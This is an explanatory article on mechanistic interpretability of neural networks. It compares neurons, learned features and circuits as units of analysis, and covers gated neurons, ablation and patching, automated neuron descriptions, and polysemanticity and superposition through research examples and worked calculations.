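# Neurons and circuits as units of analysis in neural network interpretability, and how far each scales

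## What are neurons, features and circuits?

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of research that tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by examining the network's internal parts. Engineers choose a language model's architecture, but they don't write the rules by which it works. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well, and this leaves no one with a description of how the model does it. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) trace the field's name to the researcher Chris Olah, who first used it publicly in a series of posts, begun in 2020, about image-recognition networks. They also find that people now apply the name to work ranging from strict causal analysis to any study of a model's internals.

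*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022), an informal note, compares interpreting a neural network to reverse engineering a compiled computer program. The weights correspond to the program's instructions, and the activations, the numbers the network computes on a particular input, correspond to the contents of its memory. An engineer cannot try a program on every possible input but can study its code, which is finite. This requires knowing what the variables stand for, since an instruction that adds 5 to *x* means little to someone who does not know what *x* is. A neural network's variables have no names, and it is not obvious where one stops and the next begins.

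The single neuron is the oldest candidate for the unit of analysis. Around 2023, many researchers switched to features learned by a second network, and in 2026 several groups argued for returning to neurons. Researchers on both sides also discuss circuits, which are connected groups of parts.

### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its first step replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta that interpretability researchers often use, this vector has 4,096 entries. It then passes through a stack of 32 layers, and each layer adds something to it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the update at layer *i* as

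*r*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ₋₁ + *a*ᵢ + *m*ᵢ

Here *r* is the residual stream, the running sum that every layer takes as input and adds to. The other two terms are the outputs of the layer's two blocks.

The first block, attention, produces *a*. It consists of several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head moves information from one token position to another. The second block, an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), produces *m*. It processes each token position separately, so it can use information from earlier tokens only if attention has already moved that information to the current position. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability that the token comes next.

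Because the blocks only add to the stream, a researcher can write the final vector as a sum of contributions and identify which part of the network supplied each one. This makes the analysis much easier than it would be if each layer overwrote the previous layer's output.

### The gated neuron and its two poles

An MLP layer consists of neurons. In older designs a neuron compared its input with one fixed vector and passed on the result if it was positive. Most recent models use gated neurons, which compare the input with two vectors. Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo (an open model from the Allen Institute for AI) all do this, and Google's Gemma uses a close variant. A gated neuron has a gate vector *g*, an "up" vector *u* and an output vector *w*, all fixed once training ends. If *x* is the residual stream at the current token, after a rescaling step, then

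activation = SiLU(*g*·*x*) × (*u*·*x*)

and the neuron adds activation × *w* to the residual stream. The dot products *g*·*x* and *u*·*x* measure how strongly *x* points along each vector. SiLU, also known as Swish, is the function SiLU(*z*) = *z* / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). For large positive *z* it is almost equal to *z*, for very negative *z* it is almost zero, and in between it dips slightly below zero, to about −0.28 at the lowest.

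Suppose that *g*·*x* is 3 and *u*·*x* is 2. SiLU(3) is about 2.86, so the activation is about 5.7 and the neuron adds 5.7 copies of *w*. If *u*·*x* is −2 instead, the activation is about −5.7 and the neuron subtracts 5.7 copies of *w*. A single neuron can therefore push the residual stream in two opposite directions, possibly on quite different sets of inputs. For this reason, researchers often explain the positive and negative activations separately and call each one a pole. Arora and colleagues put the sign in the neuron's label, so L23/N8079− is the negative pole of neuron 8079 in layer 23.

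Whether a gated neuron's activation is positive or negative for a given input is an accident of training. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that flipping the signs of both *u* and *w* leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged. The sign still matters when interpreting *w*. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that raises the logit of "John" in prompts about the password cracker John the Ripper and in prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so the neuron adds −*w*, and a researcher who took +*w* as its effect would get the effect backwards.

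Dividing a neuron's activations into two poles, positive and negative, can still be too coarse, because each pole covers two of the four sign combinations of the gate and up values. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, looked at a neuron in the last layer of an OLMo model whose output vector closely matches the word "again". On 67.7% of tokens the gate value was positive and the up value negative, and the strongest of these cases tended to come before adverbs such as "meanwhile" or "instead". The link to "again" appeared clearly only when both values were negative, which happened on 17.3% of tokens, for instance on "once" in "once again". Two negative values give a positive activation, but a weak one, because SiLU barely goes below zero (a gate value of −1 and an up value of −2 give about 0.5). A tool that lists only a neuron's largest positive activations would therefore have missed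 the pattern.

### Activations, outputs and the privileged basis

An MLP layer produces two lists of numbers that researchers might study. The first, the MLP activations, contains the activation of each neuron in the layer, which in Llama 3.1 8B makes 14,336 numbers per token. The layer then multiplies each activation by its neuron's output vector and sums the results to get the second list, the MLP output, which has 4,096 numbers per token in the same model. Some papers, including *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), use "neuron" for an entry in either list. It is safer to use the word only for the MLP activations, because there is much more reason to expect individual entries to be meaningful in the first list than in the second.

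An MLP's nonlinearity acts on each entry of the hidden vector separately, so the computation depends on which axes the network uses. For example, ReLU, an older nonlinearity, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the axes are first rotated by 45 degrees, the same vector becomes (1.41, 0), ReLU leaves it unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). No such nonlinearity acts on the MLP output, so one could rotate the entire residual stream, and the weights around it to match, without changing the model's behaviour, even though each entry of the output would now be a mixture of all the old entries.

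When the architecture singles out particular axes in this way, researchers say the activations have a privileged basis. Olah compares this to how a processor handles bytes. Because the hardware operates on whole bytes, programs tend to keep one piece of information in one byte rather than scatter it across memory. Similarly, activation functions often make a network more likely to align a meaningful property with a single neuron.

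This is only an encouragement, and Olah adds in the same note that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One proposed cause is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. In theory, the coordinates of the residual stream should also be arbitrary, but *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reports that in trained models they are not. The paper tentatively attributes this to the optimizer, Adam, which rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate. A coordinate can therefore stand out for reasons that have little to do with meaning.

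### Features and circuits

There is no agreed definition of a feature, and Olah finds problems with most of the candidates. The simplest defines a feature as a property of the input that a person can name and that the network encodes as a direction in activation space, such as the presence of a car in an image. This definition excludes any property that humans do not understand. Olah prefers to define features as the independent units into which a representation decomposes, while admitting that this is fuzzier. A related idea is that a feature is anything that would have its own neuron if the network had enough neurons. Some researchers count any function of the input as a feature, but then "car or cat" is as good a feature as "car", and the term no longer distinguishes a real variable from an arbitrary mixture.

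Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that "feature" is also ambiguous because researchers use it both for something inside the model, such as a neuron or a direction, and for the thing in the world that it stands for, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. Whether a model represents the bridge is a separate question from whether it does so with one neuron.

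The most common working definition, which is close to Olah's first, is that a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually modelled as a direction in activation space. A neuron is also a direction in that space, along its own axis. Much of the dispute over neurons is about whether feature directions coincide with these axes. If they do not, researchers need another way to find them, usually a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as combinations of a few directions. The directions it finds are called "learned features".

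A circuit is a set of units, together with the connections between them, that is supposed to produce a particular behaviour. Arora and colleagues define it as a sparse subgraph of the model's computation. The nodes are units, the edges represent the causal influence of one unit on another, and the same unit at two token positions counts as two nodes. A standard example involves induction heads, which Saphra and Wiegreffe use to illustrate what a mechanism is. Given the sequence "ABABA", a model predicts "B" because certain heads together locate an earlier "A" and copy the token that followed it. They note that this covers only part of the path from input to output. It does not explain how the model identifies the sequence as a repeating pattern.

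It is also unclear where one circuit ends and the rest of the network begins. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, argues that the obvious ways to define a circuit precisely do not seem consistent with one another, and that researchers have mistaken this deep problem for an implementation detail.

### Ablation and patching

To test whether a unit matters for a behaviour, researchers change its activation and measure how the output changes. Mueller and colleagues express this change as an indirect effect, which is the value of some output measure on a normal run minus its value on a run where the unit's activation has been replaced. Replacing the activation with zero, or with its average over many inputs, is called ablation, and replacing it with its value on a different input is called patching.

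After the sentence opening "The parents", a model should prefer "are" to "is". The logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" measures this preference. In an invented example, one neuron has an activation of 4 on this input, and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the difference. The rest of the model contributes 0.5 in total. The neuron's average activation over many sentences is 1, and its activation on "The parent" is −2.

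| Activation of the neuron | Value | "are" minus "is" | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 4 | 2.5 | – |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Mean ablation | 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Patching from "The parent" | −2 | −0.5 | 3.0 |

The three interventions give different effects for the neuron, and none of these is the true one. Only patching makes the model switch to "is". Patching isolates the difference between singular and plural, which is usually what researchers studying grammar want to measure, but it needs a well-matched second sentence. Setting the neuron to zero is simplest, but a neuron may rarely be at zero in normal use, so the rest of the model may behave in ways it otherwise would not.

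Real networks are also more complicated than this sum. For example, a later neuron might switch fully on if either of two earlier neurons is active. When both are active, ablating either one alone changes nothing, but ablating both removes the effect. Tests of single units can therefore miss a mechanism, which is one reason to test whole circuits. The standard scores for circuits, faithfulness and completeness, come from ablating many units at once.

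### Two separate choices

A neuron is a kind of unit, while a circuit is an arrangement of units, so "neurons versus circuits" conflates two decisions. A researcher has to decide which kind of unit to study, and whether to ask what a single unit responds to and contributes or how multiple units jointly produce a behaviour. A researcher can ask either question about any kind of unit.

| Unit | What does one unit respond to or contribute? | How do units jointly produce a behaviour? |
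|---|---|---|
| Neuron | Which texts activate the "again" neuron | Which neurons lead from "Dallas" to "Austin" |
| Attention head | Which earlier tokens an induction head draws on | How several heads continue "ABABA" with "B" |
| Learned feature | Which texts activate a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge | Which learned features lead from "Dallas" to "Austin" |

In the Dallas example, a model is asked "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" It can answer by first identifying the state as Texas, then recalling that the capital of Texas is Austin. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a circuit for this question using learned features. Arora and colleagues later traced one in a different model using neurons, and sorted the neurons that were easiest to interpret into groups that matched those in the Anthropic circuit.

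Answering one of the two questions can also help answer the other. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) work out what a neuron does by tracing which earlier units drive it and which later units use its output. Texts that look unrelated may turn out to serve the same computation. In the "John" example, a description of the texts that activate the neuron did not mention John, and Shone and Dunlap found the neuron's role only when they looked at what it adds.

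A bad choice of unit can make a circuit look more confusing than it is. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (2026) tests this on small transformers whose task is to track several independent quantities. The models keep these quantities in separate parts of the residual stream, but they need not use a separate head for each, because the task fixes only the sum of the heads' contributions. An analyst who studied one head at a time would find each one muddled, although the computation as a whole is clean.

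In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata instead distinguishes studying a network's own neurons and circuits from trying to extract a list of features with a second network. This distinction is closer to what researchers disagree about, since both camps trace circuits.

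## How are single neurons explained, and how accurate are the explanations?

To explain a single neuron, researchers usually run the model on a large collection of texts or images, pick out the inputs that activate the neuron most, and look for something they have in common. The result is a description, such as "days of the week", which researchers test in two main ways. They check how well the description alone predicts the neuron's activation on new inputs, or they ablate or patch the neuron and see whether the output changes as the description implies.

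In 2017, David Bau and colleagues automated the search for descriptions of units in image networks with a method named Network Dissection. They used images in which people had marked the regions showing particular objects, materials or colours, and looked for units that were strongly active in the same regions. Many units matched a concept. When the researchers randomly rotated the space of unit activations, far fewer of the resulting directions matched one, which is evidence that individual units align with concepts more often than random directions do.

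Also in 2017, Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One unit tracked whether the review was positive or negative, and setting its value by hand changed the tone of the text the network wrote. In 2021, Goh and colleagues found "multimodal neurons" in CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. One of them responded to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and an image of the word "spider". Researchers chose these examples because they were so clear, so the examples don't show what a typical neuron is like.

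### Descriptions written by a language model

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, set out to describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters and 307,200 neurons. They had a much larger model, GPT-4, do the work:

1. GPT-2 XL processes 50,000 text excerpts, and the researchers keep the ones on which the neuron reaches its highest activations.
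2. GPT-4 receives some of these excerpts as a list of tokens, each with the neuron's activation rescaled to run from 0 to 10, and writes a short description. In this role it is the "explainer".
3. GPT-4 then receives the description and some excerpts without their activations, and predicts a number from 0 to 10 for each token. In this role it is the "simulator".
4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the true activations. A score of 1 means that they rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

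Suppose a neuron's activations on the words "We met on Tuesday afternoon" are 0, 0, 0, 8 and 2. A simulator given the description "days of the week" might predict 0, 0, 0, 10 and 0, which would score 0.97. Given the broader description "verbs and days of the week", it might predict 0, 10, 0, 10 and 0, which would score 0.53.

Bills and colleagues also defined a stricter score based on the model's output, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, set out as

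ablation score = 1 − *D*(simulated) / *D*(mean)

*D*(simulated) is how much the model's predictions change when the simulator's activations replace the neuron's true ones, and *D*(mean) is how much they change when the neuron's average activation is used instead. A perfect description scores 1, and one that does no better than the average scores 0. Because this score takes a lot of compute, Bills and colleagues mostly relied on correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

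The neurons' descriptions scored 0.151 on average. According to OpenAI's announcement, more than 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. That is well under 1% of the total, and most of these neurons were not very interesting. Scores were lower in later layers and fell sharply for larger models.

GPT-4 accounts for some of this, since people wrote better descriptions, but it is hard to say how much. Many neurons are also polysemantic, and no short description would fit them well. Bills and colleagues also searched one layer for directions that GPT-4 could describe, adjusting each direction to raise its score. These directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The comparison favors the directions because only they were optimized for the score. It shows that directions with simple descriptions exist, but not that the model uses them.

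### Better descriptions at lower cost

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research lab Transluce applied the same basic method to a more recent model, the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. They described both the positive and negative activations of all 458,752 neurons for about 4.6 cents per neuron.

Their most effective change was to generate many descriptions and keep the highest-scoring one. For the positive pole of one neuron in the last layer, five descriptions scored between 0.01 and 0.86. The best one listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "CAB". Another, which scored 0.08, described the neuron as being about stability and reliability. A large simulator would have been too slow to score 25 candidates for every pole, so the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to do it. They also trained the explainer on descriptions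 that had scored highest in earlier rounds.

On 100 randomly chosen neurons, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average. Descriptions by a human expert, who could see the scores and revise, averaged 0.55. But the simulator was trained on machine-written descriptions, which may have biased the scores in their favour. With an ordinary Llama model as the simulator, the automated descriptions still scored higher, but the averages were only 0.38 and 0.34, so the scores depend heavily on the simulator. Even a correlation of 0.61 accounts for only about 37% of the variance in the activations.

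The two projects studied different models on different texts, which probably explains part of the rise from 0.151 to 0.61. When Choi and colleagues presented the excerpts to the explainer in the older format, scores fell but stayed above 0.151, so the newer format doesn't account for the whole rise.

Both projects gave each neuron, or each pole, a single description. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) allows several. GPT-4o first drafts a broad description and then splits it into separate conditions, such as "the token is a comment sign in Python code". A clustering algorithm groups conditions with similar wording. GPT-4o then rewrites one description from each group for up to five rounds, and is given the earlier versions and their scores. The system produced about five descriptions per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B and a little over two in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. Rewriting raised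 scores by 0.05 to 0.10, for example from 0.45 to 0.51 in layer 5 of Llama.

These gains are relative to the same system without rewriting. Liu and colleagues compare NeuronScope with Choi and colleagues' method only by showing descriptions side by side. In one example, the older method linked a layer-5 neuron to American university towns such as Corvallis, Rolla and Pullman. NeuronScope gives the neuron three descriptions: the token "Rolla", towns known for a particular institution, and any town in the world. Each description includes the one before, so they look more like one preference at three levels of strength than three unrelated meanings. The number of descriptions per neuron is therefore a poor measure of how polysemantic the neuron is.

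### What the strongest activations leave out

All these methods rely mainly on the inputs that activate a neuron most, and those inputs depend on the collection of texts. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this in an early Google transformer, which they studied in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. Among Quora questions, the sentences that most strongly activated "neuron 221" were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they began with the date of an event. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Across four datasets, the researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

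Random directions produced the same illusion. Annotators agreed that the top ten sentences shared a pattern for 80% of the neurons they checked and 82% of the random directions, compared with only 14% of randomly drawn sets of sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences in its representation space. It places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest out in almost any direction tend to resemble one another, and each dataset occupies its own region.

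However, these "neurons" were coordinates of BERT's final output vector, not MLP activations, which have a privileged basis. The tie with random directions therefore provides little evidence about MLP neurons. The warning about relying on one dataset applies to any kind of unit. Choi and colleagues took their excerpts from both web pages and chat conversations, which helps somewhat.

A description can also fail on the texts it was meant for. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested a sample of 300 GPT-2 XL descriptions from those that had scored at least 0.8. By the paper's count, about 1,700 descriptions had scored that high, or 0.6% of all neurons. For each description, the researchers collected sentences containing words that fitted it, and other sentences that activated the neuron. The neurons were active on only 64% of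 the words that fitted, and only 50% of the text that activated them matched the description. For example, a neuron described as "days of the week" did not respond to "Thursday" in one sentence but did respond to part of a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

A description with such errors could score 0.8 because Bills and colleagues computed each score on about ten excerpts, half of them strongly activating and half random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical neuron that responds only to "2000" but is described as "the years 2000 and 2001". Hardly any random excerpt contains "2001", so the mistake would almost never affect the score. Among the 300 neurons, the original score was nearly uncorrelated with accuracy on the new test (a correlation of −0.1).

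Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, however weak. This may be too strict, since a description of the strongest activations need not cover the weak ones. That could account for some of the unexpected activations, but not for the 36% of words that fit the description and produced no response from the neuron at all.

Weak activations are worth explaining only if they affect the output. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured this effect in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They set one unit at a time to zero and recorded how much the network's accuracy and error changed on each image. They then ranked the images by how strongly each one activated the unit and added up the changes, starting with the strongest activation.

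| Share of images, strongest first | Share of the unit's total effect |
|---|---|
| 0.03% | 0.26% |
| 0.2% | 1.5% |
| 2% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 31.4% |
| 50% | 77.5% |

The top 2% of activating images account for five times their share of the effect, but nearly 90% of the effect comes from the rest, where a unit can respond to something quite different. One unit in the last block of layers was most active on snow and skiing but responded to dog-like animals at lower activations. Network Dissection, which was designed to explain only the top 0.5% of activations, would have missed its response to dog-like animals.

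Neurons in language models may be more concentrated than units in ResNet-50. Still, Choi and colleagues noticed the same kind of gap in Llama, where some neurons that contributed heavily to a behaviour had activations below the range the descriptions covered.

### What activates a neuron and what the neuron does

Even a perfect account of when a neuron is active would not explain how it affects the rest of the model. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that responds to full stops. It could be making the model start the next word with a capital letter, or it could be helping to count sentences. The "John" neuron described earlier is a real case of this problem.

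Some later methods score effects directly. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* scores whether the effects of changing a learned feature are interpretable, and finds that this method explains some features that others miss. The agent-written neuron descriptions that Tigges and colleagues published in November 2026 also draw on a neuron's connections to other units.

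Huang and colleagues tested whether GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons could locate the neurons responsible for a behaviour. In tests on numbers, verbs, times and places, they chose the neurons whose descriptions best matched the concept and replaced their activations with those from another prompt. In one example, the model reads "The year after 2023 is", and the researchers patch in activations from "The year after 2000 is". If the patched neurons carry the year, the model should answer 2001.

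On most tasks, patching neurons chosen by their descriptions worked no better than patching the same number of random neurons. Only the descriptions about numbers did better. Choosing neurons whose measured activations tracked the concept worked far better. In the first layer, the top 20% by this measure produced 80% of the effect of patching the whole layer. So the neurons carried the information, but the descriptions didn't show which ones. Even when neurons were chosen by their activations, the effect required hundreds of them, and Huang and colleagues found no task on which patching a single neuron changed the answer.

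Clear-looking neurons may not be especially important either. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, examined this in image classifiers. They measured how far each unit favoured one class of image, such as cats, with the index

selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

where μ₁ is the unit's average activation on its favourite class and μ₂ its average on all the others. A unit that averages 9 on cats and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. The researchers then ablated units one by one. In a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, selectivity had almost no relation to the damage done (a correlation of 0.095). In a network trained on small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so ablating the more selective units tended to do less harm, although this came mostly from the early layers. A larger network showed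 no advantage for selective units.

Morcos and colleagues did not test selectivity for simpler features, such as fur or wheels, and they acknowledge that their result may not extend to such features. They also ablated one unit at a time, which can mislead when units are redundant, as *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found a clear example in Llama 3.1 8B, where six neurons promote words that begin with a vowel after "an". Removing several of these neurons disrupted the prediction, but removing any one did almost no damage. A correct description of any of the six would therefore have failed a test based on ablating that neuron alone. For the same reason, although Huang and colleagues could not change an answer with one neuron, this does not show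 that single neurons have no role.

### Knowledge neurons

Instead of starting with what activates a neuron, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, started with the output. They gave BERT sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and looked for the MLP neurons that contributed most to the right answer. Let *w* be a neuron's activation and P(*v*) the probability of the right answer when the neuron has the value *v* and the other neurons are left alone. The neuron's score is

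*w* × ∫₀¹ P′(α*w*) dα

The researchers raised the neuron gradually from zero to its normal value and added up the resulting changes in probability. The integral equals P(*w*) − P(0), so the score is the effect of zero ablation. They approximated the integral in 20 steps. They then kept the high-scoring neurons that recurred across most phrasings of the same fact, which left about four neurons per fact, out of 36,864 in the model.

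Setting these "knowledge neurons" to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Zeroing neurons that were merely very active lowered it by only 1.5%. Some effect was expected, because Dai and colleagues had selected the knowledge neurons for their effect on this probability. The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts of the same type, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, while facts of different types shared only 0.09.

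The neurons were also more active on web texts that mentioned both Ireland and Dublin than on texts that mentioned only Ireland. However, the blank replaced "Dublin" in the first set and a random word in the second. The neurons may therefore have been responding to a context in which "Dublin" was a likely word, whether or not the sentence expressed the fact.

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024), Niu and colleagues call the claim that these neurons store knowledge ambitious. They report that the same editing methods can change how a model handles some points of grammar, and conclude that MLP weights store complex patterns that do not amount to knowledge. Dai and colleagues' experiments are compatible with this more modest reading. They show that a few neurons make "Dublin" more likely in sentences about Ireland's capital, and a neuron could do this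 by promoting a familiar phrase.

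## Why did many researchers conclude that a neuron is the wrong unit?

When a description predicts a neuron's activations badly, the description may be poor, or the neuron may have no good short description. By 2023, many researchers believed that the neuron itself was usually the problem. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things.
2. This happens because a network represents more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons.
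3. A label for one neuron therefore describes a partly arbitrary mixture, and the real units are directions that span several neurons.

Polysemantic neurons are easy to find, but their proposed explanation, superposition, is much harder to test. The clearest evidence for it comes from very small networks.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in Google's image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To check whether these have something in common, the researchers used feature visualization, which adjusts an image step by step until it strongly activates the neuron. The resulting images showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a subtler shared property.

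Such neurons make the weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them could matter for any of 25 pairs of meanings, and the weight alone doesn't show which. Even so, after thousands of hours of studying individual neurons, Olah and colleagues thought that the typical neuron was understandable.

Neurons in language models seemed less tidy. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. One neuron in the smallest model responded to "prime factors", "International Coven" and many other phrases. Of the 20 examples that activated it most strongly in a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 came from the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". Anyone who looked only at those 20 would have missed almost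 everything else that activates the neuron.

Whether two things are unrelated is partly a matter of judgement. Gurnee and colleagues would call a neuron polysemantic if it responded to dice and poetry, but not if it responded to knives, forks and spoons. They admit they have no formal rule for telling these cases apart.

### The car feature in the dog neurons

Olah and colleagues also found a clue to why neurons become polysemantic. One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars by looking for windows above wheels. The next layer spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, so the network mixes cars with dogs after having separated them. They called this mixing "superposition" and interpreted it as a way to save neurons for more important tasks, which does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

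Geometry makes the idea plausible. A space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A network could use one of these directions for each feature, with some interference between them, so that an active feature makes others look slightly active too.

### A network small enough to work through

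Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether training produces such an arrangement. Nobody has a complete list of a real network's features, so they invented some. Each input *x* is a list of *n* numbers, one per feature. A feature is active with probability *p*, in which case it takes a random value between 0 and 1, and otherwise it is zero. The network compresses the *n* numbers into *m* numbers, where *m* is smaller than *n*, and then tries to recover the originals:

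*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Each column of *W* is the direction that represents one feature. To reconstruct a feature, the network takes the dot product of *h* with that direction, adds a bias from *b* and replaces a negative result with zero. Training minimizes the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance.

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. The network can store the features in opposite directions by setting *W* = (1, −1), so that *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂. With a bias of zero, there are two kinds of input to consider:

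- If *x*₁ is 0.8 and *x*₂ is 0, then *h* is 0.8. The two readings are 0.8 and −0.8, and ReLU turns the second into 0, so both are correct.
- If *x*₁ is 0.8 and *x*₂ is 0.5, then *h* is 0.3. The readings are 0.3 and 0, so both are wrong by 0.5.

Without the ReLU, the first input would also produce a large error, so a purely linear network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions.

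The network can instead drop the second feature by setting *W* = (1, 0). It then recovers *x*₁ perfectly, and the constant prediction that minimizes its error on *x*₂ is the average value, *p*/2. For two equally important features, the average squared error is *p*/3 − *p*²/4 if the network drops one and *p*²/3 if it overlaps them.

| How often each feature is active | Error from dropping one | Error from overlapping both |
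|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

Overlapping is better when each feature is active less than about 57% of the time. Dropping a feature causes error whenever that feature is active, while overlapping causes error only when both are active at once, which is much rarer if features are sparse. The choice also depends on how important each feature is. If each is active 10% of the time, dropping the second is better only if it is less than about 6% as important as the first. Elhage and colleagues found the same kind of sharp switch between dropping and overlapping in networks they trained.

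They also trained networks to fit five features of varying importance into two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept only the two most important. When each was active 20% of the time, it stored four features as two opposite pairs and dropped the fifth. At 10%, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon.

The pentagon produces false readings even when only one feature is active. If all five directions have length 1, a feature at full strength gives a reading of 1 along its own direction, 0.31 along each of the two neighbouring directions and −0.81 along the other two. ReLU removes the negative readings but not the readings of 0.31. The trained networks reduced these with a slightly negative bias, which also lowered the true reading, and compensated by making the directions a little longer.

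### From directions to neurons

The compressed numbers in this model are not neurons, because they do not pass through a nonlinearity. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the middle layer, which gave it a privileged basis. For each level of sparsity, they trained 1,000 networks with ten features and five neurons and examined the one with the lowest error.

| How often each feature is active | What the five neurons represent |
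|---|---|
| About 50% or more | Five features, each with its own neuron |
| About 20% to 50% | Three features with their own neurons, and three that share two neurons |
| About 15% | Two features with their own neurons, and five that share three neurons |
| About 5% to 8% | Eight features, with every neuron shared |
| 4% or less | Ten features, each represented by a pair of neurons |

Even with a privileged basis, then, sufficiently sparse features share neurons.

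The neurons in these networks only had to pass information along. In another experiment, 40 neurons had to compute the absolute values of 100 features. If features don't share neurons, each feature needs two, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 features. When features were active 30% of the time, each neuron served a single feature. At 10%, a few neurons served several features, and at 0.1%, all of them did. The networks could therefore compute with overlapping features as well as store them, although the results were approximate.

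At intermediate levels, many neurons had one main feature with a large weight and others with smaller weights. Such a neuron's strongest activations would nearly all come from its main feature, while its weaker activations would come from a mix of features. This could be one reason descriptions based on a neuron's strongest activations often fail on the rest.

### Polysemanticity without superposition

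Researchers often use "polysemanticity" and "superposition" interchangeably. Chan (2024), in *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, argues that this confuses an observation, polysemanticity, with one of its possible explanations, superposition. An MLP layer that represents more features than it has neurons must have some polysemantic neurons, but neurons can also be polysemantic in a layer that has no more features than neurons.

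For example, a network can multiply two numbers by using the identity

*xy* = ((*x* + *y*)² − (*x* − *y*)²) / 4

Some of the network's neurons would track *x* + *y* and others *x* − *y*. A researcher who varied *x* and *y* separately would find that each neuron responded to both, and might call the neurons polysemantic even though the network represents only two quantities. Chan also describes networks that represent features nonlinearly, and networks that memorize data in a dense code with no meaningful features. The known examples of such codes are probably too contrived to arise in training.

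Training may also fail to align features with neurons even when a network has enough neurons. In small experiments, Chan found that networks wide enough to give every feature its own neurons reached zero error, but some of their neurons were still polysemantic.

Superposition can also occur without polysemantic neurons. Elhage and colleagues point out that word embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the start of a model, could hold more features than they have dimensions. An embedding's coordinates are not neurons, so it makes little sense to ask whether each one has a single meaning.

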